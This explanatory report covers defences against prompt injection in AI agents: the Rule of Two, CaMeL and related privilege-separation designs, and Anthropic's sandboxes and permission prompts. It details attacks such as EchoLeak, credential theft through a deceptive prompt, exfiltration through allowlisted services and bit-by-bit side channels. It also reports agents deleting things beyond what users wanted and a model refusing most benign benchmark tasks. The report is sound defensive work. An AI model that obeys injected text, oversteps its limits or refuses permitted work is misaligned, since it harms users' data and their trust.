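| Research assistant | Reads any website | Uses a browser without the user's logins | Fills in forms and sends requests freely |
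| Internal coding agent | Reads only material from approved authors | Works on live company systems | Changes those systems |

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers making changes as well as communicating. An injected command to delete files would violate the Rule of Two even if no data left the company.

The rule only covers attacks that arrive as text. The gym-booking assistant that removed a stranger from a waiting list could access and change a sensitive system, but no attacker had given it any input, so it could have complied with the rule. Meta says the rule does not replace least privilege or protect against an agent's own mistakes.

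### Counting the paths

It is possible to count the ways an agent could leak data. Suppose the shop's assistant reads three untrusted sources: customers' emails, product reviews and suppliers' websites. It also has access to three private stores, which are the order database, the staff records and the supplier contracts. Data can leave by two outbound routes, through emails that the assistant sends or through images that load from the web. If any source can influence the use of any store and any route, then:

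dangerous paths = sources × stores × routes = 3 × 3 × 2 = 18

| Change to the assistant | Sources | Stores | Routes | Dangerous paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Add a tool that can post to a website | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Remove one store | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Remove one route | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Remove both routes | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove all private access | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

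An attacker needs only one path, so going from 18 paths to nine does not halve the risk. If the shop blocks web images, the attacker can try email instead. A partial reduction helps most when it removes the easiest path or the most valuable data. If no paths remain, however, even an assistant that obeys every injected instruction cannot leak anything.

This is only true if the designer has counted correctly. A mailbox counts as both private data and outside content, since it holds private messages and strangers can write to it. Ways out are even easier to miss. Microsoft's list of them includes images, clickable links and tools that write to public places. It also includes covert channels, in which an attacker learns something, perhaps only one bit at a time, just by observing whether the agent used a tool.

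Later flaws in Copilot show how hard it is to find every attack path. In June 2026, a year after EchoLeak, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a chain of three flaws in Copilot's enterprise search. According to The Next Web, an attacker could have stolen emails, calendar entries and files after an employee clicked one link to a genuine Microsoft address. According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), Varonis then found another flaw that let attackers extract data with a specially written link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in August. Both attacks started with a link instead of an email, so keeping outside email away from Copilot would not have been enough to prevent them.

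Reddy and Gujral went through EchoLeak step by step to see which defences should have stopped it. They conclude that the attack would have failed if Copilot had answered from internal sources by default and used outside messages only when the employee asked for them. They also expect that strictly limiting where the browser can send requests would work, but that scanning outgoing traffic for personal data would not. They did not reproduce the attack or test the defences, so these are predictions. Copilot already had a list of permitted sites, so limiting destinations only works if none of the permitted sites will pass data on.

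### Why filters do not settle the matter

A filter that reliably removed the attacker's instructions before the model read them would make this counting unnecessary. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who sends 14 emails has a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one through. With 100 emails, the chance is over 99%.

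Even this calculation may overstate the filter's protection, because attackers can learn from their failures. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its rules. It used adaptive attacks, which take account of the defence and keep changing until something works, rather than the fixed attacks that Xiang and colleagues criticise in benchmarks. Automated searches produced some of the attacks, and people produced others. The attacks defeated all twelve defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

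Some of the twelve defences were changes to how developers trained or prompted the model, not filters. The tests were also harder on the defences than many real attackers would be, because an outsider usually can't see how a company's filter works or try thousands of variations unnoticed. However, Aim's researchers got past Copilot's classifier without inside access. A filter that stops only careless attackers is useful, but it is a weak basis for giving an agent access to every file an employee can read.

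Companies keep adding filters for prompt injection without claiming to have solved it. In July 2026, Microsoft added a detector to its email security service that automatically quarantines messages it flags with high confidence as containing an injection (Microsoft, 2026). Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

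### Injections on the public web

In April 2026, Google published a measurement of how often people attempt this. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. They first looked for typical phrases, such as instructions addressed to "an AI". They then used Gemini to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results. Without these extra steps, most of the matches would have been articles about prompt injection.

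Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden text telling assistants to change their tone. Some website owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, while others tried to get assistants to recommend their business. Some wanted to keep AI systems away, including one whose site sent them to a page of text that never finished loading.

Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and they were crude. It did not see significant use of the more advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Some pages contained commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, but Google thought these commands were unlikely to work. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

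These results suggest that data theft through public web pages was still rare in early 2026, but they provide little evidence about cases like EchoLeak. The archive contains no private email and leaves out most social media. Searching for typical phrases is also more likely to find crude attacks. An injection that reads like ordinary business correspondence, such as the email about a restructuring that OpenAI reproduced, would probably not match. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work.

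### Whether a useful assistant needs all three

The obvious objection to the Rule of Two is that it forbids the assistants people want. Someone who asks an assistant to deal with their inbox wants it to read messages from strangers, look up private information and reply. Reddy and Gujral concede that if Copilot ignores outside messages, it may miss relevant information. Meta accepts that some popular uses will not fit the rule easily.

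One reply is that a job may require all three properties without requiring them at the same time. The shop could split its assistant's work into three sessions:

| Session | Sources | Stores | Routes | Dangerous paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market research | Reviews, suppliers' websites | None | Web images | 2 × 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Customer service | Customers' emails | Order database | Email | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
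| Internal administration | None | Staff records, contracts | Email, web images | 0 × 2 × 2 = 0 |

The shop still uses every source, store and route, but only one of the 18 paths is left. The shop can make that path much less dangerous by showing the assistant only the orders of the customer who wrote and allowing replies only to the address on file. An injected email could then expose little more than that customer's orders, and the reply would go to the customer even if somebody else had sent the email.

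The sessions must stay separate for this to work. If the administration session reads the research session's summary of suppliers' websites, an injection can reach it through the summary. The administration session would then have one untrusted source, two stores and two routes, which makes four dangerous paths. Meta describes another arrangement, in which an agent starts with internet access and no private data. When it needs internal systems, it gains access to them but permanently loses the ability to communicate, so any attacker's instructions it still carries can't make it send anything out.

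Another reply to the objection is to give the agent read-only tools, which can look things up but not change them. These prevent an injected command from deleting records or issuing refunds. They are less reliable against theft, because requesting a web page sends information to whoever runs the site. In EchoLeak, Copilot leaked data without changing a file or sending an email. A read-only agent therefore needs limits on the addresses it can open. Meta's travel assistant, for example, can't open an address it has composed itself, so it can't send out private data by writing it into an address.

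Where a task needs all three properties, a person can be asked for approval before any data is sent out. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it. This keeps most of the convenience, but it only works if users read what they approve instead of clicking through out of habit. The software must also recognise that data is about to leave. In EchoLeak, the browser requested the image as soon as the answer appeared, so there was no point at which the user could be asked.

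Human approval works least well for agents that run in the background, because nobody is watching them and constant requests for permission would defeat their purpose. Meta hopes that other AI systems will eventually be able to supervise these agents. Such a supervisor would have to recognise malicious requests, so it could fail in the same way as a filter.

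## CaMeL and the separation of instructions from untrusted data inside an agent

The shop can divide its assistant's work into sessions, but it can also divide a single agent so that one part reads strangers' text and a different part decides what to do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, works this way. It fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, then checks where each piece of data came from before using it.

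### From OpenSSH to two language models

The idea is older than language models. OpenSSH is a program for logging in to a computer over a network. Its server needs administrator rights to log people in, but it also has to process data from strangers before it knows who they are. A mistake in the code that processes this data could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

In 2003, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman described how to split such a program into two processes, a technique called privilege separation. One process keeps the administrator rights, while the other handles the stranger's data with very few rights and must request anything sensitive from the first. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2026) point out that this protects the system only if the interface between the two processes is well designed.

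*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a similar split for agents. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The designer assumes that an attacker could take over the quarantined model at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, passes messages between the two models.

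Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model sends the controller commands to fetch the email, store it as VAR1, and summarize VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores the summary as VAR2. The privileged model then sends a command to display VAR2. It receives only the names VAR1 and VAR2, not the email or the summary, so an instruction hidden in the email reaches only the quarantined model.

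The controller can pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model if it can check the answer first, for instance when the answer must be one of five categories. Free text might contain another injection, so the privileged model must receive only a variable name that stands for it.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through undoes the protection. It also trusts everything the user enters, including text someone tricked them into pasting. Debenedetti and colleagues later found another weakness, in the values the quarantined model supplies.

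### How CaMeL carries out a request

The CaMeL paper gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. Under the Dual LLM pattern, the quarantined model extracts the address from the notes. If an attacker has tampered with them, the model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant will send the document there. The attacker doesn't need to add an action to the plan, because the plan already includes sending a document.

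CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", therefore checks the data as well as fixing the plan. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of the Python language. A simplified program for Bob's document might look like this:

```
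notes = find_meeting_notes("latest")
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The privileged model writes all five lines before anything opens the notes. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs them:

1. It fetches the notes and attaches tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities. These record where the data came from and who may read it.
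2. It gives the notes to the quarantined model and asks for the document's name and Bob's address. The program can insist on a particular format, such as a valid email address.
3. It tags both answers as coming from the notes, because anyone who could write in the notes could have influenced them.
4. It fetches the document, which has its own tags.
5. Before sending the email, it checks the tags against a policy. One policy might allow emails only to addresses the user already trusts. Another might require that the recipient is allowed to read the attachment.

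If an attacker has replaced Bob's address in the notes, the quarantined model returns the false one in the correct format, and the first four lines run as usual. The policy check then finds an unknown address that came from the notes, so the interpreter can ask the user before sending anything. An added instruction in the notes to forward the user's whole mailbox has no effect, because no line of the program reads the mailbox.

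This arrangement can also improve privacy. The quarantined model has the easier job, so it could be a small model running on the user's own computer. The company that runs the privileged model would then see the request but not the notes.

### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines separately the two kinds of protection that CaMeL offers. The first is control-flow integrity, which keeps the agent's tool calls within a plan based only on trusted information, such as the user's request and the tool descriptions. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan the agent follows, but cannot add a branch. For example, a plan might have the agent email the accountant if an invoice is overdue and file the invoice otherwise. A forged invoice could trigger the email but not a payment.

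The second protection is that every tool call must comply with the policies. Without policies, the agent would still follow its fixed plan, but Bob's document would go to the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, reaches a similar conclusion about two-model agents. An injection cannot add a tool call, but it can corrupt an answer that the plan then uses. In one example, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, which the plan sends out. Tags on the data let a monitor stop this.

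Tags can still miss a leak through the choice of branch. In another example from the analysis, the plan takes one of two branches depending on the quarantined model's answer to a question. The private notes contain either 1 or 0, and the injection makes the answer match them. No tool call contains the number, so the monitor detects nothing wrong, but anyone who can see which branch the agent took now knows the number.

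Each yes-or-no choice reveals at most one bit. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so an attacker would need about 20 choices to learn it, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. This is slow but could be worthwhile for a password. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working leaks of this general kind in their own system, one of them through errors that an attacker could trigger.

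### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have mostly tested these designs on AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents handle office work, Slack messages, bank payments and travel bookings. It contains 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals, and the attacks are injected into the results that tools return. A test measures how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, in its developers' own tests, completed 77% of tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks that CaMeL is designed to prevent succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

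CaMeL reduced task completion far more with a weaker model. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, ran it with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of successful attacks fell from 41.5% to zero, but the share of completed tasks fell from 61.9% to 30.9%. To save computing time, they gave the privileged model three attempts at each program instead of ten. They say the CaMeL team reported about 35% with all ten, so the extra attempts would have recovered only a small part of the loss.

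One reason for the loss is that the privileged model must write code for results it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent can look at a calendar and see how it lists dates, whereas CaMeL's program has to get the format right in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe every tool's output format, as CaMeL's developers had done, before the system performed reasonably.

Stronger models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues also used AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents carry out together. Running CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, helped create CaMeL, but the separate test with Gemini 2.5 Flash also suggests that weaker models lose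 a lot of performance.

CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, found it much slower than filters or protective prompts. CaMeL's programs are usually longer than an ordinary request to use a tool, and a second model has to process the untrusted results.

AgentDojo is becoming less useful for measuring how much protection CaMeL adds. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the benchmark for groups of agents and found that GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. They warn that the attacks may be too weak, since large tests with adaptive attacks have had some success against every leading model. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even when there was no attack, possibly because the environment looked like a security test, so its score would be a poor guide to its performance on real work.

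### Designs that let some information through

Some tasks are hard to plan without looking at the data first. If a user asks an assistant to complete today's tasks from a to-do list, the right actions depend on what is on the list. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call this a data-dependent task in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. A task is data-independent if the same sequence of actions works whatever the data contains. Emailing today's schedule to a colleague is usually data-independent, because the assistant only has to fetch the schedule and send it.

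Costa and colleagues, all at Microsoft, built a system called FIDES for both kinds of task. It keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each action after the previous one. Each piece of data has a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read it, and an integrity label, which records whether it came from a trusted source. When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter labels. For example, if Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Chloe may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both:

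{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Chloe} = {Ben}

A summary of one trusted and one untrusted file is untrusted. If untrusted text enters the model's input, a policy can stop the agent from taking consequential actions, such as emailing an outside address. To keep those actions available, FIDES stores the text under a name, as in the Dual LLM pattern, and the model continues without seeing it. When the model needs a fact from the hidden text, a quarantined model can extract it in a fixed format.

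With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but some attacks succeeded without them. With the policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1. With the policies off, it completed 6.3% fewer. The extra machinery for hiding data therefore makes the agent somewhat less capable, but seems to give a net benefit when the policies would otherwise block much of the agent's work.

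Jacob and colleagues allow a wider set of tasks by restricting what the quarantined agent can send to the privileged one. It may send whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. They call this type-directed privilege separation because it restricts messages by data type, meaning the kind of value, such as a number. They also limit the length of any list it sends, since an attacker might otherwise encode a message in a long series of numbers.

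They built three agents to show how this works:

- A shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The agent uses the median scores.
- A scheduling agent receives the other person's suggested times as choices from a list of hourly slots. A description of the meeting stays behind a name.
- A bug-fixing agent receives the type of bug and the numbers of the files and lines that look suspicious, but not the bug report itself.

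No injections succeeded against any of the three. In the bug-fixing case, some information has to get through. When Hu and colleagues let none pass from a bug report to the agent making the repair, the agent fixed none of the bugs, while an undefended agent fixed 61.2%.

The paper's own design, Twin Agent, passes on ordinary-language hints of up to 100 characters after a detector has checked them. It fixed 62.5% of the bugs at about twice the cost of the undefended agent. Static attacks succeeded 97.0% of the time against the undefended agent and never against Twin Agent, but adaptive attacks succeeded against it 4.7% of the time. Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee because it relies on a short hint being unlikely to mislead a strong model.

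*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* places CaMeL among six patterns that share a rule: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. In the simplest pattern, the model translates a customer's request into one of several prepared actions and never sees the results. In another, a separate model reads each document and answers one question about it, such as whether it is an invoice. A malicious document can then cause that model to count it as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the agent treats the other documents.

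The designs differ mainly in what the model that chooses the actions can learn from untrusted text:

| Design | What that model receives | What an injection can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Dual LLM | Names that stand for hidden text | The text behind the names, including a recipient's address |
| CaMeL | Nothing while the program runs | Values that the policies allow, and the choice between existing branches |
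| FIDES | Labelled data, names or answers in a fixed format | Anything that the policies allow |
| Type-directed separation | Numbers, yes-or-no answers and fixed choices | Which of the permitted values it receives |
| Twin Agent | Short hints in ordinary language | The content of the hints |

### The OpenClaw experiment

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) compares the effect of separating agents with that of restricting their messages. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for agents that use many tools. Cheng and Tsao, of the security company Trend Micro, took 22,899 attack emails from a Microsoft competition in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. A single agent running GPT-5 mini resisted about 97% of them, and the researchers tested their defences on the 649 that succeeded.

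One defence split the agent in two. A reader agent could open emails and store a summary, but had no tool for sending email. An actor agent could send email, but saw only the summary. The other defence required the summary to be in JSON, with labelled fields such as the sender, the subject and any action items.

| Setup | Successful attacks out of 649 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no defence | 649 | 100% |
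| Single agent with structured summaries | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents with ordinary summaries | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents with structured summaries | 0 | 0% |

Separating the work between two agents clearly had a larger effect than structured summaries. With structured summaries alone, the agent that read the attack could still send email. This defense was weakest against attempts to steal budget figures, 28.3% of which succeeded. With two agents, none of those attempts succeeded, even without structured summaries.

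It is less clear that structured summaries add anything once the agents are separate, because the difference is only two attacks. Even the perfect score leaves some uncertainty, because if attacks like these succeeded 0.46% of the time, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 649 attempts.

The choice of attacks probably also made the defences look better. All 649 had worked once against the single agent, but a model doesn't always respond the same way, so some might have failed on a second try even without a defence.

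More importantly, nobody had adapted the attacks to the defence. Material from the injections still appeared in 63.7% of the structured summaries, although the actor did not carry out the attackers' instructions. An attacker who knew about the two agents could try to write an injection that would remain in the summary and influence the actor. CaMeL would not give its privileged model such a summary.

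### What separation leaves open

An answer restricted to a number can still be false. Suppose the shop's quarantined model can report only an order number and a type of complaint. A customer can no longer inject a command to refund every order, but can still claim that an undamaged lamp arrived broken. Jacob and colleagues leave such false information out of their threat model. One dishonest review would not distort the shopping agent's median scores, but 50 reviews bought by a seller would.

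An attacker can also put false content in a permitted message. If an assistant emails a user's schedule to their boss, an injection in the calendar cannot add another email to a fixed plan, but it can alter the schedule the boss receives. CaMeL isn't designed to prevent attacks that only produce misleading text. Such attacks can still do serious harm if someone bases a decision on a false summary.

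The policies are another weak point because somebody has to write and maintain them. If the shop's policy trusts every address in the contact list, and the shop automatically adds new customers to that list, an attacker can become trusted just by placing an order. A stricter policy would interrupt users for approval more often. The CaMeL paper acknowledges both the work of maintaining policies and the risk that users tired of these requests will approve anything. Willison is also nervous about leaving policies to ordinary users. He writes that after two decades in application security, he still hasn't fully worked out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service.

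Policies also rely on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues write that in the deployed form of FIDES, data counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. That goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, under which unlabelled data would count as untrusted.

Some tasks require untrusted text to cause an action. For example, a user may want an assistant to read each email and add any meeting invitation to the calendar. A CaMeL program can do this, but then anyone can fill the calendar by sending invitations. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve each entry, which removes much of the convenience. According to Narisetty and colleagues, nobody has a principled way to tell which tasks of this kind can be made secure.

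CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that one CaMeL agent could pass untrusted text to another as part of a request, and the second agent would treat it as a trusted instruction. In their version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it, although CaMeL is meant to rule out such attacks altogether. The rate fell to zero when the agents sent instructions and untrusted data to each other separately. Separating them reduced the share of completed tasks on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

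### Adaptive attacks and use in practice

Most of these results come from tests with fixed attacks. The twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* also looked strong against fixed attacks, before adaptive attacks defeated them. Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe therefore ran an adaptive test in June 2026 on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules but, unlike CaMeL, doesn't track where data came from.

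Without a defence, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time. Progent reduced this to 4.2% for ordinary attacks and 2.6% for adaptive ones. With Progent, however, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 45.2% without it, and made about 15 times as many calls to a model.

The test used a small model, a limited set of tasks and one type of adaptive attack, and the results have not been peer reviewed. The lower rate for adaptive attacks may mean only that these attacks were weak. Narisetty and colleagues also have a commercial interest, because LaunchSafe is building its own tools on this approach, though they are open about the limits of the evidence.

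*AutoDojo* (2026) did test CaMeL against adaptive attacks, on five models. Fewer than 3% of attacks succeeded on any model, and adaptive attacks succeeded about as often as fixed ones. This supports the argument that an attacker gains less by adapting to a fixed program than to a filter, because the attacker's wording cannot add a line to the program. CaMeL's usefulness again depended on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed only about 26% of tasks without an attack.

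There is little evidence that production systems have adopted CaMeL. The studies here tested research code on benchmarks, and none reports a commercial product that uses CaMeL. Narisetty and colleagues refer to a deployed form of FIDES, which suggests that Microsoft's design has gone further toward deployment, but they don't name a product.

A company would have to rewrite its agent to use CaMeL, or adopt a new planning component to use FIDES. It could add Progent to an existing agent without changing the agent's code, but Progent checks only the tool's name and the values the agent passes to the tool. It can block an address that isn't on an approved list, but it can't determine whether an approved address came from the user or from a stranger's email.

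## Claude's containers and virtual machines, which limit what an agent can reach

A company can run its agent unchanged in an environment that limits which files the agent can open and which computers it can contact, instead of rewriting the agent to use CaMeL. The same limits apply whether the agent makes a mistake, follows an injected instruction or does something harmful that its user requested.

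Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes three environments that limit what an agent can reach and several ways they failed. It is a company's account of its own products, though an unusually detailed one. Willison (2026) called it "fantastic", and he often complains that sandbox makers document their products too poorly for him to know how far to trust them.

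Anthropic argues that better models and safeguards have made failures rarer (lower f), while the damage one failure could do keeps growing because agents have more access (higher c). By May, the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Claude Opus 4.7 gave in to about 0.1% of single injection attempts on one benchmark, but to 5–6% when attackers had 100 tries and could adapt.

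### The three environments

Programs open files and network connections through the kernel, the core of the operating system. In an operating-system sandbox, the kernel blocks some of these requests from the program and anything it starts. A container also gives the program its own set of files. Operating-system sandboxes and containers usually share a kernel with the rest of the computer, so a flaw in it could let a program out. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor separates it from the real computer.

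In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The container uses gVisor, which handles many of the code's requests itself so that fewer reach the server's kernel. Claude can read and write files in the container, but the files last only for the session, and the code can't reach the user's computer. Anthropic turns network access off by default for new Enterprise customers, while Team customers start with access only to package managers, which supply software libraries.

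This design poses little risk to the user. The main danger is that an attacker could escape the container and reach Anthropic's own systems or other customers' data, so most of the work before launch was conventional server security.

Claude Code, a programming agent, runs on the developer's computer and needs the files and command line there. At first, it could read files freely but asked permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic later added an operating-system sandbox, which the developer has to switch on. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation, sandboxed commands can by default read most of the computer, write only in the project folder and contact only approved domains, such as github.com. A proxy outside the sandbox relays their network traffic and checks the destinations.

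Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why the sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. With unrestricted network access, the agent could send out the developer's login keys. If it could change any file, it could alter the system to get its network access back.

The third product, Cowork, is for office workers, who can't be expected to know whether a command is safe. Its first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine could access only a folder the user chose and Claude's settings folder. The user's passwords and keys stayed outside the virtual machine, in the computer's keychain, and the virtual machine received a temporary token that gave it limited access.

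| | claude.ai container | Claude Code with its sandbox | Cowork's local virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can read | Files in the container | Most of the computer | The chosen folder and Claude's settings |
| Can write | Files in the container | The project folder | The same folders, unless the user or company makes them read-only |
| Can contact | Nothing, or approved domains, depending on the plan | Approved domains | Approved domains |
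| User's credentials | On the user's computer, out of reach | Often on the same computer, where commands can read them unless a setting prevents it | In the keychain, outside the virtual machine |
| Blast radius | The session's files | The project for damage, and anything readable for theft | The chosen folder and any services the user connects |

Anthropic has changed Cowork twice since then. The agent stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the program that runs the agent onto the user's computer and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. The company says this made little difference to security. But Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* shows that the agent then read files and fetched web pages from outside the virtual machine. Permission checks in Anthropic's application, rather than the hypervisor, limited those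 actions.

Since July 2026, Cowork has run on Anthropic's servers by default, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026). Only existing desktop installations can still run it locally. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a temporary sandbox for each session and a proxy outside it that checks all outgoing traffic. Credentials for connected services, such as email, never enter the sandbox. Claude has to request files on the user's computer through the desktop app, which opens only the folders the user has connected. This design is close to that of claude.ai, but its drawback is that Claude now processes those files on Anthropic's servers.

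### How much approval achieves

Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them. But most of the requests were probably harmless, so users could have approved this many even if they read every prompt.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence and puts the approval rate at 97%. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

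The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than someone with their own files at risk. People also seem to pay more attention to some questions than to others. When Claude asks users to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time.

The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, because Claude no longer had to ask about commands that stayed within the limits. A developer who used to see 50 prompts would see eight. If fatigue is the problem, those eight will probably get more attention, although the study did not compare people with and without the sandbox. The 84% figure also does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stops.

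A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing the prompts by default with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study, far more than the testers did.

The classifier did somewhat worse on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes testing it on 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, for example by deleting something it was not asked to delete. The classifier missed 17% of them. It had usually identified the danger but wrongly judged that the employee had agreed to it.

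Auto mode therefore looks like an improvement on approval by tired users, but it still relies on detecting harmful commands. When the classifier misses one, the damage depends on what the command can reach. Anthropic says in its documentation that the classifier is not an isolation boundary, and that the command sandbox isn't enough for an unattended agent, even with auto mode.

### When the user gives the harmful instruction

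In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an employee could be tricked into using Claude Code to steal data. The researcher sent the employee an email that looked like an ordinary request to run a prompt. The prompt mixed routine steps with an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Anthropic reports that Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 repetitions.

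The 96% figure comes from one prompt, so it doesn't show how often Claude would obey such requests in general. But the result does expose a weakness in defences that compare an agent's actions with what its user wants. The user had unknowingly asked for the theft, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. An approval prompt might not have helped either, since the employee believed the task was legitimate. CaMeL's plan would also have included the theft, and only its policies could have stopped it.

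Anthropic concludes that only limits in the environment work in this situation. Claude can't send credentials it can't read, and it can't send anything to an address the network blocks.

Claude Code's default sandbox settings provide only part of this protection. Commands can read most of the computer's files, which often include credentials. When a command tries to contact a new domain, Claude Code asks the user for approval, but in this case the attacker has already deceived the user. A company can change a setting to block unapproved domains without asking.

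The test also created an unexpected risk. When Anthropic's staff shared the prompt on Slack to discuss it, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### Approved destinations

Egress control usually relies on an allowlist, which names the only destinations an agent may contact. Cowork's list had to include Anthropic's own service, because the product can't work without it. But that service also stores files for anyone with an Anthropic account, including attackers.

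Outside researchers reported an attack in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions for Claude to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account on this service. The virtual machine worked as designed, but the attacker still got the files because the service was on the proxy's list of allowed destinations.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy checks traffic to Anthropic's service and accepts only requests that carry the session's own token, so Claude can no longer use the attacker's account. It has to be inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

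The company used to think of an allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now thinks of each entry as permission to use every function at that address, which makes all of those functions part of the attack surface. Suppose the shop's coding agent may contact a code-hosting site to download libraries. If anyone can also publish files on the site, an injected instruction could make the agent publish the shop's customer list there. A single allowed address can therefore provide several outbound routes, and the shop should count each one.

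Claude Code's built-in proxy can't tell whether an agent is downloading a library or uploading a customer list, because it checks only the name of the destination and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic's documentation warns that allowing broad domains such as github.com can let data out, and that a program may be able to disguise where it is connecting. Companies can substitute a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic. Limiting how much data an agent can send would also reduce the loss, but a password is small enough to fit under almost any limit.

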